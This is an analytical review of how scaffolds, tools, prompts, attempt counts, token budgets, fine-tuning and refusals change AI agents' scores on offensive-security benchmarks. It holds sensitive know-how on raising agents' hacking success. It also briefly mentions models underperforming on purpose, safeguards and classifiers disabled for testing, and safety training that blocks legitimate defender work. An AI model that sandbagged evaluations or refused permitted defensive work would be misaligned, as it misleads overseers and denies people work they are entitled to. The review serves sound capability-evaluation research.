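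| Corrected memory-corruption score | Old prompt, 1 attempt | AddressSanitizer only, 1 attempt | Naptime, 1 attempt | AddressSanitizer only, 20 attempts | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

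With one attempt, scoring with AddressSanitizer raised GPT-4 Turbo's result from 0.12 to 0.26, although the model had no new information and no tools. The full Naptime setup scored 0.32, so better error detection accounts for 0.14 of the 0.20 improvement and the rest of Naptime for 0.06. Comparing 0.12 directly with 0.32 would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the agent's tools.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower with the full Naptime environment (0.22) than with AddressSanitizer alone (0.27), and GPT-3.5 Turbo also scored slightly lower. Glazunov and Brand report no confidence intervals, so the smaller of these differences could be due to chance. With 20 attempts, all four models did better with Naptime. By then, scores with AddressSanitizer alone had almost stopped rising, while scores with Naptime were still improving. Longer attempts also helped. With 32 steps instead of 16, Gemini 1.5 Pro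 reached 0.76 at 20 attempts.

The announcement reported that the score in this category rose from 0.24 to 0.76, measured before the correction. The two GPT models scored 0.14 and 0.16 in Meta's paper, not 0.24, so the announcement's two figures apparently come from different models as well as different methods.

None of these results isolates the debugger's effect. Compared with AddressSanitizer alone, Naptime added written reasoning, feedback, a code browser, Python and the debugger all at once. Python might account for much of the gain, since one sub-task in the benchmark requires converting whole numbers into their 32-bit binary form, which is easy for a script and error-prone for a language model. Another Naptime run with only the debugger removed would settle the matter, but Glazunov and Brand did not report one.

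### Why more tools can lower a score

With the old prompt, a model only had to produce one string, but in Naptime it had to request the right code, write valid Python, run the target and report the result. A mistake in any of these steps could make the attempt fail. A model that gets each of eight necessary calls right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, completes the chain in 0.95⁸, or 66%, of attempts. At 99% per call, this rises to 92%. Real agents can often recover, but the example shows why a small difference in reliability matters much more in an environment with many steps.

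Glazunov and Brand give this explanation for the smaller models' difficulties, and they left out Mistral's models because they couldn't get the multi-step set-up to work reliably with Mistral's interface. Their results only partly fit the explanation. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the smaller Gemini model, doubled its single-attempt score on the corrected memory tasks, while the larger one did worse. On the buffer overflow tasks, the wording of the prompt largely held Flash back, and adding one sentence raised its best score to 0.72.

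*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares two ways of giving nine models the code in two reverse-engineering challenges. In the baseline runs, the models fetched code through an MCP server. In the comparison runs, they had no such tools but received the complete decompiled or disassembled program in the prompt. The complete code improved understanding mainly among the open-weight models. For the frontier models as a group, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The complete code probably helped because models with tools had to search for functions and piece the fragments together.

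On one of the challenges, two strong models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K3, did worse without the interactive tools when the code came from r2dec, another decompiler. The experiment changes how the model receives the code, but every condition includes decompiled or disassembled code, so it can't show how much a decompiler helps compared with having none.

### Experiments that remove the debugger

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean test of a debugger in an offensive task. Pu, Li and colleagues gave an agent the patch for a known Linux kernel vulnerability, the source code and a virtual machine running the unpatched version. The agent had to write a program that crashed this kernel. The researchers tested GPT-5.1 Codex Max at its highest reasoning setting and GPT-5.1 Codex at a medium setting on 100 real vulnerabilities.

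For the ablation, the researchers removed the GDB tools and all instructions about GDB, told the agent not to install a debugger, and checked the logs to confirm that it had complied. They changed other parts of the set-up in separate experiments.

| Change to the set-up | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, solved of 100 | GPT-5.1 Codex, solved of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 47 |
| None, second run | 52 | not run |
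| No GDB | 55 | 47 |
| No command-line utilities for specific kernel subsystems | 46 | 50 |
| No general advice on how to investigate | 50 | 46 |
| No written description of the repair | 39 | 36 |

Removing GDB hardly changed either score, although in the original runs the agents had set breakpoints in 62 and 60 of the 100 cases and nearly always reached at least one. Pu and colleagues read ten of the successful runs and found that GDB mostly confirmed what the agent already believed and rarely led to an important correction.

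With the full prompt, Codex Max set debugger breakpoints in 33 of its 56 successful runs. Without the general advice, it did so in 5 of 50, but its score fell by only six points, a drop that was not statistically significant.

These numbers can't rule out a modest benefit. When Pu and colleagues ran Codex Max twice without changing anything, 11 cases succeeded only the first time and 7 only the second. If the runs with and without GDB differ on a similar number of cases, the standard error of the difference is about √18, or 4.2 cases, and the 95% margin is about eight percentage points, so a five-point gain from the debugger could easily go unnoticed.

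The agents also had unusually good alternatives to a debugger, more than an agent would have with only a stripped binary. They could read the source code and the repair, and the kernel's built-in memory checker logged errors. When Pu and colleagues took away the networking utilities, the agents wrote the system calls into their own programs instead. One agent had previously got around a mistake in its first program by switching to a utility. Without the utility, it read the kernel code more carefully and found the mistake.

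Pu and colleagues found that the written description of the repair mattered more than any tool they removed. Wijayadi and colleagues also found that information had a large effect. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 flaws and captured five flags when it had the repaired program, but only 11 and two without it. The repaired program helped the agent locate the flaw and check whether an input crashed only the vulnerable version.

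### Debuggers in repair tasks

Researchers have run more debugger ablations on agents that repair software. These show how much the result depends on the design of the comparison, though they don't measure attack ability. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) compared two agents on 500 Python repair tasks, with three runs of each. One had a general shell and the other an interactive debugger instead. With the shell, both models solved an average of 56.7% of tasks. With the debugger, Nemotron-3-Ultra solved 49.6% and GPT-OSS-120B solved 40.3%.

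This comparison shows that a debugger could not replace a shell for these models. Magnuson and colleagues separately tested whether a debugger helps an agent that already has a shell, and found no improvement. Unlike the other agent, the debugger-only agent could not edit any code until a debugger command had succeeded. The researchers added this rule after early runs in which the agent kept editing without inspecting the program.

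They also found that single runs can make two tools appear complementary. After one run of each agent, the debugger had solved some tasks that the shell had not, which looked like evidence of a distinct skill. But a second shell run also solves tasks that the first one missed. To allow for this, they compared a mixed pair of runs with two shell runs. If the shell agent solved a task in c of three runs and the debugger agent in d of three, the estimated chance that at least one run in a mixed pair succeeds is:

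1 − (3 − c)(3 − d) / 9

The mixed pair solved an average of 60.3% of tasks with Nemotron-3-Ultra and 60.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Two shell runs solved 62.7% and 64.7%. Most of the debugger's apparent specialisation was therefore ordinary variation between runs.

*DebugHarness* (2026) reports the opposite result for repairing security flaws. Its agent resolved 77.0% of the cases with no debugger, 82.0% with standard GDB, and 89.5% when it also had exact replay of a recorded run and a better view of the memory that the program had allocated. More than half of the gain came from these two additions, so an evaluator who tests only standard GDB may underestimate what a debugger can contribute. A debugger may also be more useful for repair because the agent has to trace a crash back to its cause, whereas the agents in Pu and colleagues' experiment started with a repair that pointed to the flaw.

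How a model accesses the debugger and how it is trained can also affect whether the debugger helps. In Debug2Fix, a study described by Magnuson and colleagues, giving the debugger directly to the main agent was ineffective, but handing the debugging to a separate agent improved repairs. In another study, SWE-PDB, untrained models seldom inspected the running program, and training increased both their use of the debugger and their success.

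### What remains untested in attack tasks

Older ablations of attack agents removed several tools at once. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, the full EnIGMA system solved 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench, its interactive tools contributed 2.1%, and worked examples in the prompt contributed 6.2%. If these contributions are percentage points, the tools accounted for about four of the 200 challenges and the examples for about 12. Turtayev and colleagues later challenged the idea that agents need such tools.

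Ji and colleagues' test of CTFAgent's tool module had the same limitation. In a separate experiment, they removed the written hints that the scaffold retrieved for the model, and the agent solved 14 fewer tasks on InterCode-CTF. Text in the prompt therefore affected the score in both systems.

None of these studies isolates the effect of Ghidra or GDB on a current model's performance with a stripped binary. Pu and colleagues isolated the debugger's effect, but with source code available and models older than GPT-5.6. Wijayadi and colleagues used current models and stripped binaries but removed no tools. A decompiler probably matters more when there is no source code to read, but these studies don't establish how much. A comparison without Ghidra would also need to account for standard utilities that list machine instructions, such as objdump, which Codex called more than 4,000 times in *CyberBinGym*.

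### One agent or several

The arrangement of agents is another part of the scaffold that can change the score. In *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, David and Gervais (2026) compared five arrangements on 20 small vulnerable services, using three models and the same tools and prompts. They tested every combination once with the source code and once with only a network connection to the service, for 600 runs in total. A run succeeded if the system identified the right type of flaw and an automatic check confirmed that the system could exploit it.

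The cost per run in this table follows from the success rate and the cost per success that they report.

| Arrangement | Success | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | 2.9 cents |
| Three independent agents, best result kept | 64.2% | 9.2 cents |
| Three agents that vote | 45.8% | 9.7 cents |
| A planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | 4.2 cents |
| A hybrid with two branches | 51.7% | 8.0 cents |

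The three independent agents did best, but they never communicated, and together they cost about three times as much as one agent. Their advantage is roughly what one would expect from giving a single agent three attempts. To show that teamwork helps, an evaluator would need to compare the team with three separate runs of the single agent. The voting system cost slightly more than one agent but did worse, because each member voted only for its favourite hypothesis and the system tested no more than two. The planner pursued a single hypothesis, so a wrong first choice ended the run.

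Access to the source code raised the success rate from 32.7% to 67.0%, a larger effect than any change in how the agents were arranged. The best and worst arrangements were 27.5 percentage points apart. Source code also reduced the benefit of extra agents. Three independent agents beat one by 20 points without it (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 33.3) and by 6.7 points with it, where the interval had a lower bound of zero.

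## How prompts, planning and refusals change the score

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do. It includes the choice of tools, the prompt, the planning steps in the scaffold, the number of attempts, the settings that control the model's word choice, and extra training. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds set-ups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

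Write S(m, e) for the score of model m under elicitation e. For a decision about risk, the evaluator wants to know the ceiling, the best score that any realistic effort would achieve:

C(m) = maxₑ S(m, e)

Success on a test shows that the model has the ability, unless the task is faulty or the model got lucky. A failure shows only that the evaluator's effort in that test was not enough. Failure is better evidence of inability if the evaluator keeps trying new approaches and the score stops rising, but someone else may still find an approach that works.

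*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) calls a developer's capability evaluation a lower bound because an outsider with a better scaffold or more compute can exceed it. A model might also underperform on purpose. The paper recommends that developers publish the result as a lower bound and disclose how they obtained it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the same reasoning to academic papers, arguing that a capability claim made without describing the elicitation applies only to the configuration tested.

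What counts as realistic effort depends on the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy that scales elicitation to the resources of the attackers in its threat model and names fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups as possible methods. The review gives the policy 75% on this criterion, partly because the policy doesn't specify the resources it assumes those attackers have.

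### One scaffold for every model, or one tuned to each

Running every model with the same prompt, tools and limits makes a ranking fairer, since no model scores higher just because someone spent more time on its setup. It also lets evaluators repeat the test on later models. For a release decision, whether the model can do something dangerous matters more than its rank. A scaffold tuned to the model is better for testing this, because attackers will also adapt their methods to the model they have.

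Giving every model the same prompt can still favour some of them, as Glazunov and Brand found with Naptime. In the buffer overflow tasks, the model had to make a program print a score that the program could not reach in normal use. Meta's prompt didn't tell the model that this required exploiting a memory flaw, so Glazunov and Brand left that out of their prompt. They later added a sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and exploit it to make the program output a score of 1.0. This raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72. They expected a similar gain for GPT-3.5 Turbo but reported no test of it.

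Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored 0.99 without the sentence, so the gap between the two Gemini models was 0.73 with the first prompt. With the second, it would be about 0.27 if Pro's score stayed the same. Whether the extra sentence is fair depends on what the task is meant to test. The sentence gives away part of the answer if the model is supposed to discover that the program has a flaw. If the task is meant to test exploitation, however, scores from the first prompt partly measured whether the model understood the question.

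Tuning makes the score depend on the evaluator's skill and time, so two tuned scores may differ because one team worked harder. Tuning on the test tasks may also produce a scaffold that works well only on those tasks. The AI Security Institute's checklist addresses some of these problems by including a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against data leakage, and the institute's researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked. Evaluators with the resources should tune on separate tasks and publish both a standard score and a tuned one for each model.

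### From 26 tasks to 81 on InterCode-CTF

Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research showed in December 2024 how much tuning could raise a score on InterCode-CTF. They left out 15 of the 100 tasks because twelve needed unavailable internet resources, two required the model to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. On the remaining 85 tasks, GPT-4o solved 26 with ten actions and one attempt per task. The older GPT-4 solved 40, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 49. With ten attempts per task and no other changes, GPT-4o solved 43 and GPT-4 solved 53.

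After reading the logs, they changed the scaffold in four ways:

- **Memory.** The agent saw its full history instead of the last five commands, and the limit on each output rose from 500 to 3,500 characters.
- **Turns.** It got 12 turns instead of ten.
- **Format.** The researchers turned on OpenAI's structured output feature, which makes the model answer in a fixed form, so that it produced valid commands and flags more reliably.
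- **Software.** They switched to Kali Linux and installed the programs and Python packages that the model had tried to use, along with a tool for cryptography puzzles.

They then compared ways of making the model plan. With Plan&Solve, the scaffold lists the files in the folder and asks the model for a plan, which the model revises before the sixth turn. With ReAct, the model writes a thought about what it has seen so far before choosing each command. GPT-4o solved 83% of the tasks with ReAct and ten turns. Plan&Solve did better than the original agent but worse than ReAct.

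A third method, Tree of Thoughts, tries five possible commands at each step and continues with the two most promising. Before trying each command, the scaffold has to reset the machine and repeat all earlier commands. Tree of Thoughts added little on such simple tasks, and several attempts with ReAct worked better.

The final agent combined ReAct with one planning step that used o1-preview. With 30 turns and five attempts per task, it solved 81 of 85 tasks. Turtayev and colleagues say this hybrid solved four more tasks, but their first ReAct agent solved 83%, or about 71, so the increase over that agent is ten. They may have meant ReAct with more turns and attempts, which solved 78.

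The scaffold mattered enough to reverse the order of the models. When GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, replaced GPT-4o in the final agent, it solved 71 tasks, 22 more than o1-preview had solved with the original scaffold. However, GPT-4o-mini also had o1-preview's plans and five attempts.

### What the ablation can support

To find out which parts of the final agent mattered, Turtayev and colleagues changed one at a time.

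| Change to the final agent | Solved of 85 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| No added packages | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| Commands stopped after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for the plan | 79 | 2 |

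They report no repeat runs or confidence intervals, although they had noticed early on that an agent could solve a task once and fail it the next time with identical settings. A simple test shows how much this matters. If a change has no real effect, any task that only one of the two agents solves is equally likely to favour either agent. The result that looks least like chance is one in which the changed agent loses d tasks and gains none. The probability of a result at least this lopsided, in either direction, is:

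2 × (1/2)ᵈ

The probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance is 25% for a loss of three tasks and 12.5% for a loss of four. It falls below the usual 5% threshold only at a loss of six. Five of the seven changes, including removing planning and removing the added packages, therefore had effects that can't be distinguished from chance.

The two larger losses are stronger evidence of a real effect. The full agent failed only four tasks, so a changed agent could gain at most four. Without structured output, the probability is between 0.8% (eight tasks lost, none gained) and 7.7% (twelve lost, four gained). For the smaller model, it is between 0.2% and 3.1%. These figures are not corrected for the seven comparisons, and correcting them would weaken both results.

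Planning and extra packages may still be useful, even though removing them lowered the score only slightly. An agent with 30 turns and five attempts can often make up for a missing component, and when an agent already solves 95% of the tasks, its score can't rise much. Planning might matter more on harder tasks or with a single attempt.

Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but their ablation has no row with it removed. The increase from 26 tasks to about 71 came from ReAct together with the longer memory, the structured output and the new software. Their comparison with Plan&Solve is better evidence for ReAct, though it doesn't show how much of the total gain came from ReAct.

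The researchers also developed the agent on the same 85 tasks they used to score it, and chose its software packages by watching what the model tried to use. The result shows that GPT-4o could solve these tasks, apart from any whose flags it remembered from training. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent would do on new puzzles of similar difficulty.

### Whether interactive tools were unnecessary

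Turtayev and colleagues banned text editors and all other interactive tools. Their agent still solved a larger share of its tasks than EnIGMA, which had a debugger and network sessions, and they concluded that strong performance doesn't require such tools. This is correct for the 81 tasks their agent solved, since it found those flags without them.

But the 85 tasks include only one on binary exploitation. The 26 reverse-engineering tasks are at high-school level, and a debugger is most likely to help with much harder programs. In tests by Zhuo and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 86.8% of InterCode-CTF but only 18.2% of the harder NYU CTF Bench, and DeepSeek-V3 solved 82.5% and 6.2%. These agents had EnIGMA's interactive commands, so their low scores on NYU CTF Bench aren't evidence that such commands help, either. Only an ablation on hard binaries would settle whether they do.

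GPT-5.5, a far stronger model, scored 94.1% on Cybench with a plain shell, which is newer evidence for Turtayev and colleagues' position. But Cybench also has few relevant tasks. Zhuo and colleagues count two binary exploitation tasks and six reverse engineering tasks among its 40.

### Temperature and other settings

A language model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The temperature T controls how strongly it favours them:

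pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

At a temperature near zero, the software almost always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures produce more varied text. A second setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough for their probabilities to add up to at least p.

In *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026) varied the temperature, top-p and maximum number of tokens in an existing multi-agent system, which had one attempt at each of 50 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. At the default settings (temperature 1, top-p 1 and 4,096 tokens), Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 tasks. It solved 32 to 34 with top-p between 0.25 and 0.85, and also solved fewer than 38 at intermediate temperatures and at the other two token limits. The researchers conclude that high temperature and top-p help strong models explore.

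The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Claude's best result in all three comparisons is 38 tasks, each time with the default settings, so the three peaks are probably the same run. If that run was lucky, it would appear as a peak in all three comparisons. Under the test used above, the difference between 34 and 38 tasks could also be due to chance, even if the better run solved every task that the other one solved. Either way, tuning did not improve on Claude's default settings, and it gained GPT-4.1 only one task (21 instead of 20).

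GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks with a token limit of 4,096 but only ten with a limit of 8,192. Shao and colleagues suggest that longer text distracts the model, but they did not test this. An evaluator who chose the higher limit would have reported half the score, so evaluators should report settings like this one even when nobody has tuned them.

### Training as elicitation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. It changes the model itself, but a capability evaluation may still need to include it, because an attacker with a copy of the model can fine-tune it too.

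Zhuo and colleagues had two open models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, attempt the CTF-Dojo challenges. They then fine-tuned three sizes of another open model, Qwen3, on 486 successful runs. The table shows the results for the largest Qwen3 model, averaged over three attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Qwen3-32B before | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% |
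| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All tasks | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% |

This is a gain of about 32 tasks, half of them from InterCode-CTF. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 (30.3%) and clearly better than Qwen3-Coder (24.5%), the two models that produced its training examples.

It is unclear how much of this ability the model already had. The large gain from 486 examples suggests that it had much of it. But the score kept rising as Zhuo and colleagues added examples, which suggests that the model was also learning something new. It may have been learning partly how to operate the scaffold, since they used EnIGMA+ both to collect the training runs and to test the result. For a risk assessment, how easily the model improved matters more than why. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore recommends that developers of open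 models run elicitation tests before release, because they can't control the model afterwards.

To get more successful runs for training, Zhuo and colleagues also gave the models hints from people's published solutions, with any flags removed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solve rate on the CTF-Dojo challenges rose from 36.2% to 46.4%, even though only 150 of the 658 challenges had a matching solution. The higher figure measures performance with task-specific hints, which an attacker facing an unfamiliar system wouldn't have.

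### Refusals that look like failures

A model may also have a skill but decline to use it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Many also add classifiers, which are separate systems that can detect and block dangerous requests or answers. OpenAI uses both and also monitors for abuse afterwards. A refused or blocked attempt scores zero, like any other failure.

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, combine skill and refusals in one formula. If P is the share of tasks that a model can solve and R is the share that it refuses, its utility is:

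U = P × (1 − R)

Eight models each attempted 20 web security tasks five times, all in OpenAI's Codex scaffold. The tests measured skill on practice servers that were obviously fake, and refusals on the same servers when they appeared to belong to real organisations. The last column of this table is derived from the study's figures.

| Model | Refused | Utility | Implied skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% |
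| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 appear about equally skilled, but counting only completed tasks would have given one a score of 74% and the other 13%. Nemotron almost never refused but still solved almost nothing, largely because it made malformed tool calls and ended runs too early. The remaining four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Nova 2 Lite) refused 99% to 100% of the tasks and had a utility of zero.

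A refusal rate from one test can't be used to correct the score of another. In the paper's first set of tasks, six of the eight models refused at least 70% of the tasks. In the second set, which had more realistic targets, six of the eight refused 5% or less, and the paper's headline finding of near-zero refusal rates comes from this set. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing everything in the first set to refusing nothing in the second, but GPT-5.2 still refused 62% of the second set.

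In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tried to isolate the effect of safety training by comparing four open models with versions that other people had altered to refuse less. Each version made five attempts at each of 30 small vulnerability-analysis tasks. The official Gemma 4 31B succeeded in 0.7% of its runs and the altered version in 14.0%. For a second Gemma model, the rates were 0.0% and 10.7%.

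Refusals can't explain the larger model's gap, because David and Gervais recorded none in its runs. Both altered Gemma versions also did better than the official ones on ordinary coding tasks. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the official version did better (5.3% against 2.0%), and the altered Llama 3.1 couldn't follow the tool format. Altering a model to remove refusals can evidently change its abilities too, so these versions are a poor guide to how the official model would do if it never refused. David and Gervais also had to make their scaffold more forgiving, because interface errors caused most of the failures of several official versions in early runs with a strict command format.

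Evaluators can also mistake a technical fault for a refusal. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude refused 42% of the time. The published version withdraws the figure because the supposed refusals were errors from Anthropic's overloaded servers. Conversely, evaluators can miss filtering by the provider, which may leave no visible refusal in the transcript. *FUSE* (2026) reports that its measure of this silent filtering ranged from 0 to 78.6% across twelve models. Such filtering makes it hard to separate the model's behaviour from that of the service around it.

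Tests of defensive work have the same problem. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analyses data from NCCDC, a student cyber defence competition in the US, and argues that safety training can block legitimate work by defenders.

### Testing without safeguards

Evaluators who want to know the most a model can do often ask the developer to turn off some safeguards. According to OpenAI, AISI disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers for a test in July 2026 to measure the model's underlying capability. The result matters even if the public never gets the version without classifiers, because classifiers can fail and vetted customers may have fewer restrictions.

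"Without safeguards" can mean different things. In cyber evaluations it described in 2026, Anthropic removed the usual classifiers and monitoring but kept each model's safety training, so the models could still refuse. It sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. Evaluators who test a model with only its classifiers turned off still need to count refusals in the transcripts, because otherwise a model that often refuses will look unskilled.

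Some developers release the same model in two configurations under different names, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 has those safeguards lifted and is available only to a few trusted partners. A low cyber score for Fable 5 would mainly reflect the safeguards, and a high score for Mythos 5 would not show what the public can do with Fable 5.

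The safeguards can also change between versions. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5 but lets it do some vulnerability discovery. If Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5 on a test of vulnerability discovery, part of the increase may come from this change in safeguards. To measure the change in skill, an evaluator would have to compare Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1.

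## Attempts, tokens and cost

Evaluators also decide how many times a model may attempt a task and how long each attempt may last. These limits can affect a score as much as the prompt does. In tests by Turtayev and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o solved far more tasks with ten attempts at each than with one.

### Several attempts at one task

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

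pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 10% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

In practice, evaluators don't know p. They run n attempts, count c successes and estimate pass@k from those numbers. Simply using c/n for p gives an answer that is too low on average. *Benchmarks as Software* instead uses an unbiased estimator from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues:

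pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn at random from the n recorded ones all fail. For example, if two of ten attempts succeed, there are 252 ways to draw five attempts, and 56 of those draws contain no success. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or 78%, while the simple formula gives 67%.

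Evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, because the average success rate alone does not determine it. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts at a benchmark. Its pass@10 is 65% if it has a 10% chance on every task, but only 10% if it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others.

A few failures also don't show that a task is beyond a model. A model with a 45% chance of success per attempt will still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

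### When an attacker can try again

A high pass@10 matters most when an attacker loses only time and money by failing. Someone looking for flaws in a program on their own computer can restart the agent as often as they like, and no one else will notice the failures.

On a live system, a failed attempt may crash the service, lock an account or alert the defenders. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the attack. The probability that the attack continues after any given attempt is then 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The chance of success within ten attempts is 0.1 × (1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … + 0.45⁹), or 18%, far below the pass@10 of 65%. If the first failure always ends the attack, the chance of success is just the single-attempt rate of 10%.

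Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long engineering tasks, where solution quality is a matter of degree. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 54.6% on average and 68.3% when the grader picked the best of eight attempts. Across models, agents that instead used their own test results to pick an attempt kept only about half of such gains. Picking is often easier in hacking tasks, because a crash or a working login shows that the attempt succeeded.

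### Limits on a single attempt

A token budget usually covers everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. Long attempts use it up quickly because the scaffold resends the history at every turn. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* estimates that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, take about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn.

Turn limits disadvantage models that work in many small steps. In the Cybench runs by Kassianik and colleagues, GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt and DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145, although their attempts cost about the same (36 and 42 cents). A limit of 50 calls would barely affect GPT-5.5 but would cut off many of DeepSeek's attempts, some of which succeeded only after more than 800 calls.

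With a time limit, the score also depends on how fast the scaffold and the provider's servers are. A money limit is the easiest to relate to an attacker's resources, but the same limit buys more work when prices fall. How much work it buys also depends on which costs the evaluator counts. Kassianik and colleagues counted model fees but not the cost of running the test machines.

Results can also depend on whether the agent is told its limit. Cole and colleagues found that Claude models stopped on their own after using about the same share of the available time, whether the limit was long or short. A long attempt cut off early may therefore differ from one in which the agent was given a short limit from the start. Many studies still estimate the effect of smaller budgets by cutting long attempts short, because this is much cheaper than rerunning the tests at every budget.

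A large token budget is of little use if the model's context window fills up first. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens and the window holds 200,000, it is full after 100 turns. Because the model rereads its history on every turn, it has by then read about 10 million tokens in total (2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100)). If the attempt had to end there, about 40 million tokens of a 50-million-token budget would go unused.

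Compaction solves this by replacing earlier turns with a summary, usually written by the model itself. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes a set-up that compacts the history when it exceeds 130,000 tokens, while Kassianik and colleagues did so when it filled 90% of the context window. A summary can omit a password or an address that the agent needs later, so two evaluations with the same token budget can still differ in how much information the agent retains.

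Many publications don't report the limits used in their tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* lists 61 sources for the benchmarks it covers. Of these, 69% don't state a token budget, 77% a time limit, 93% a turn limit and 56% the number of attempts per task.

### What longer attempts add

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* presented tests that AISI ran with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models. Each used some of its own private tasks and tested models from November 2025 and earlier. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both with some form of compaction. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones.

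AISI found that success rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget. If S(B) is the success rate at budget B, and g is the gain from each doubling, then:

S(B) ≈ S(B₀) + g × log₂(B / B₀)

AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 times as many tokens, or 4.6 doublings, so g, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The relationship can't continue indefinitely, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

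AISI's later post, *More compute, more capability*, suggests why scores rise so steadily. Tasks that take people longer also tend to need more tokens, so each increase in the token budget lets agents complete more tasks. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared human completion time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. This minimum grew as a power of the human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0.

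AISI also states that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These examples are hard to reconcile with the exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so with an exponent of 1 a week-long task should take 2,400 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. If the week-long task took a billion tokens, the one-minute task would take more than 400,000 rather than thousands.

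*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results for ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks, with five attempts per task. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens by the paper's lenient test, which requires recent progress at a rate of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two extra successes between 25 and 50 million tokens are enough to pass. The models had therefore not completely levelled off, but this result does not show that much larger budgets would bring substantial gains.

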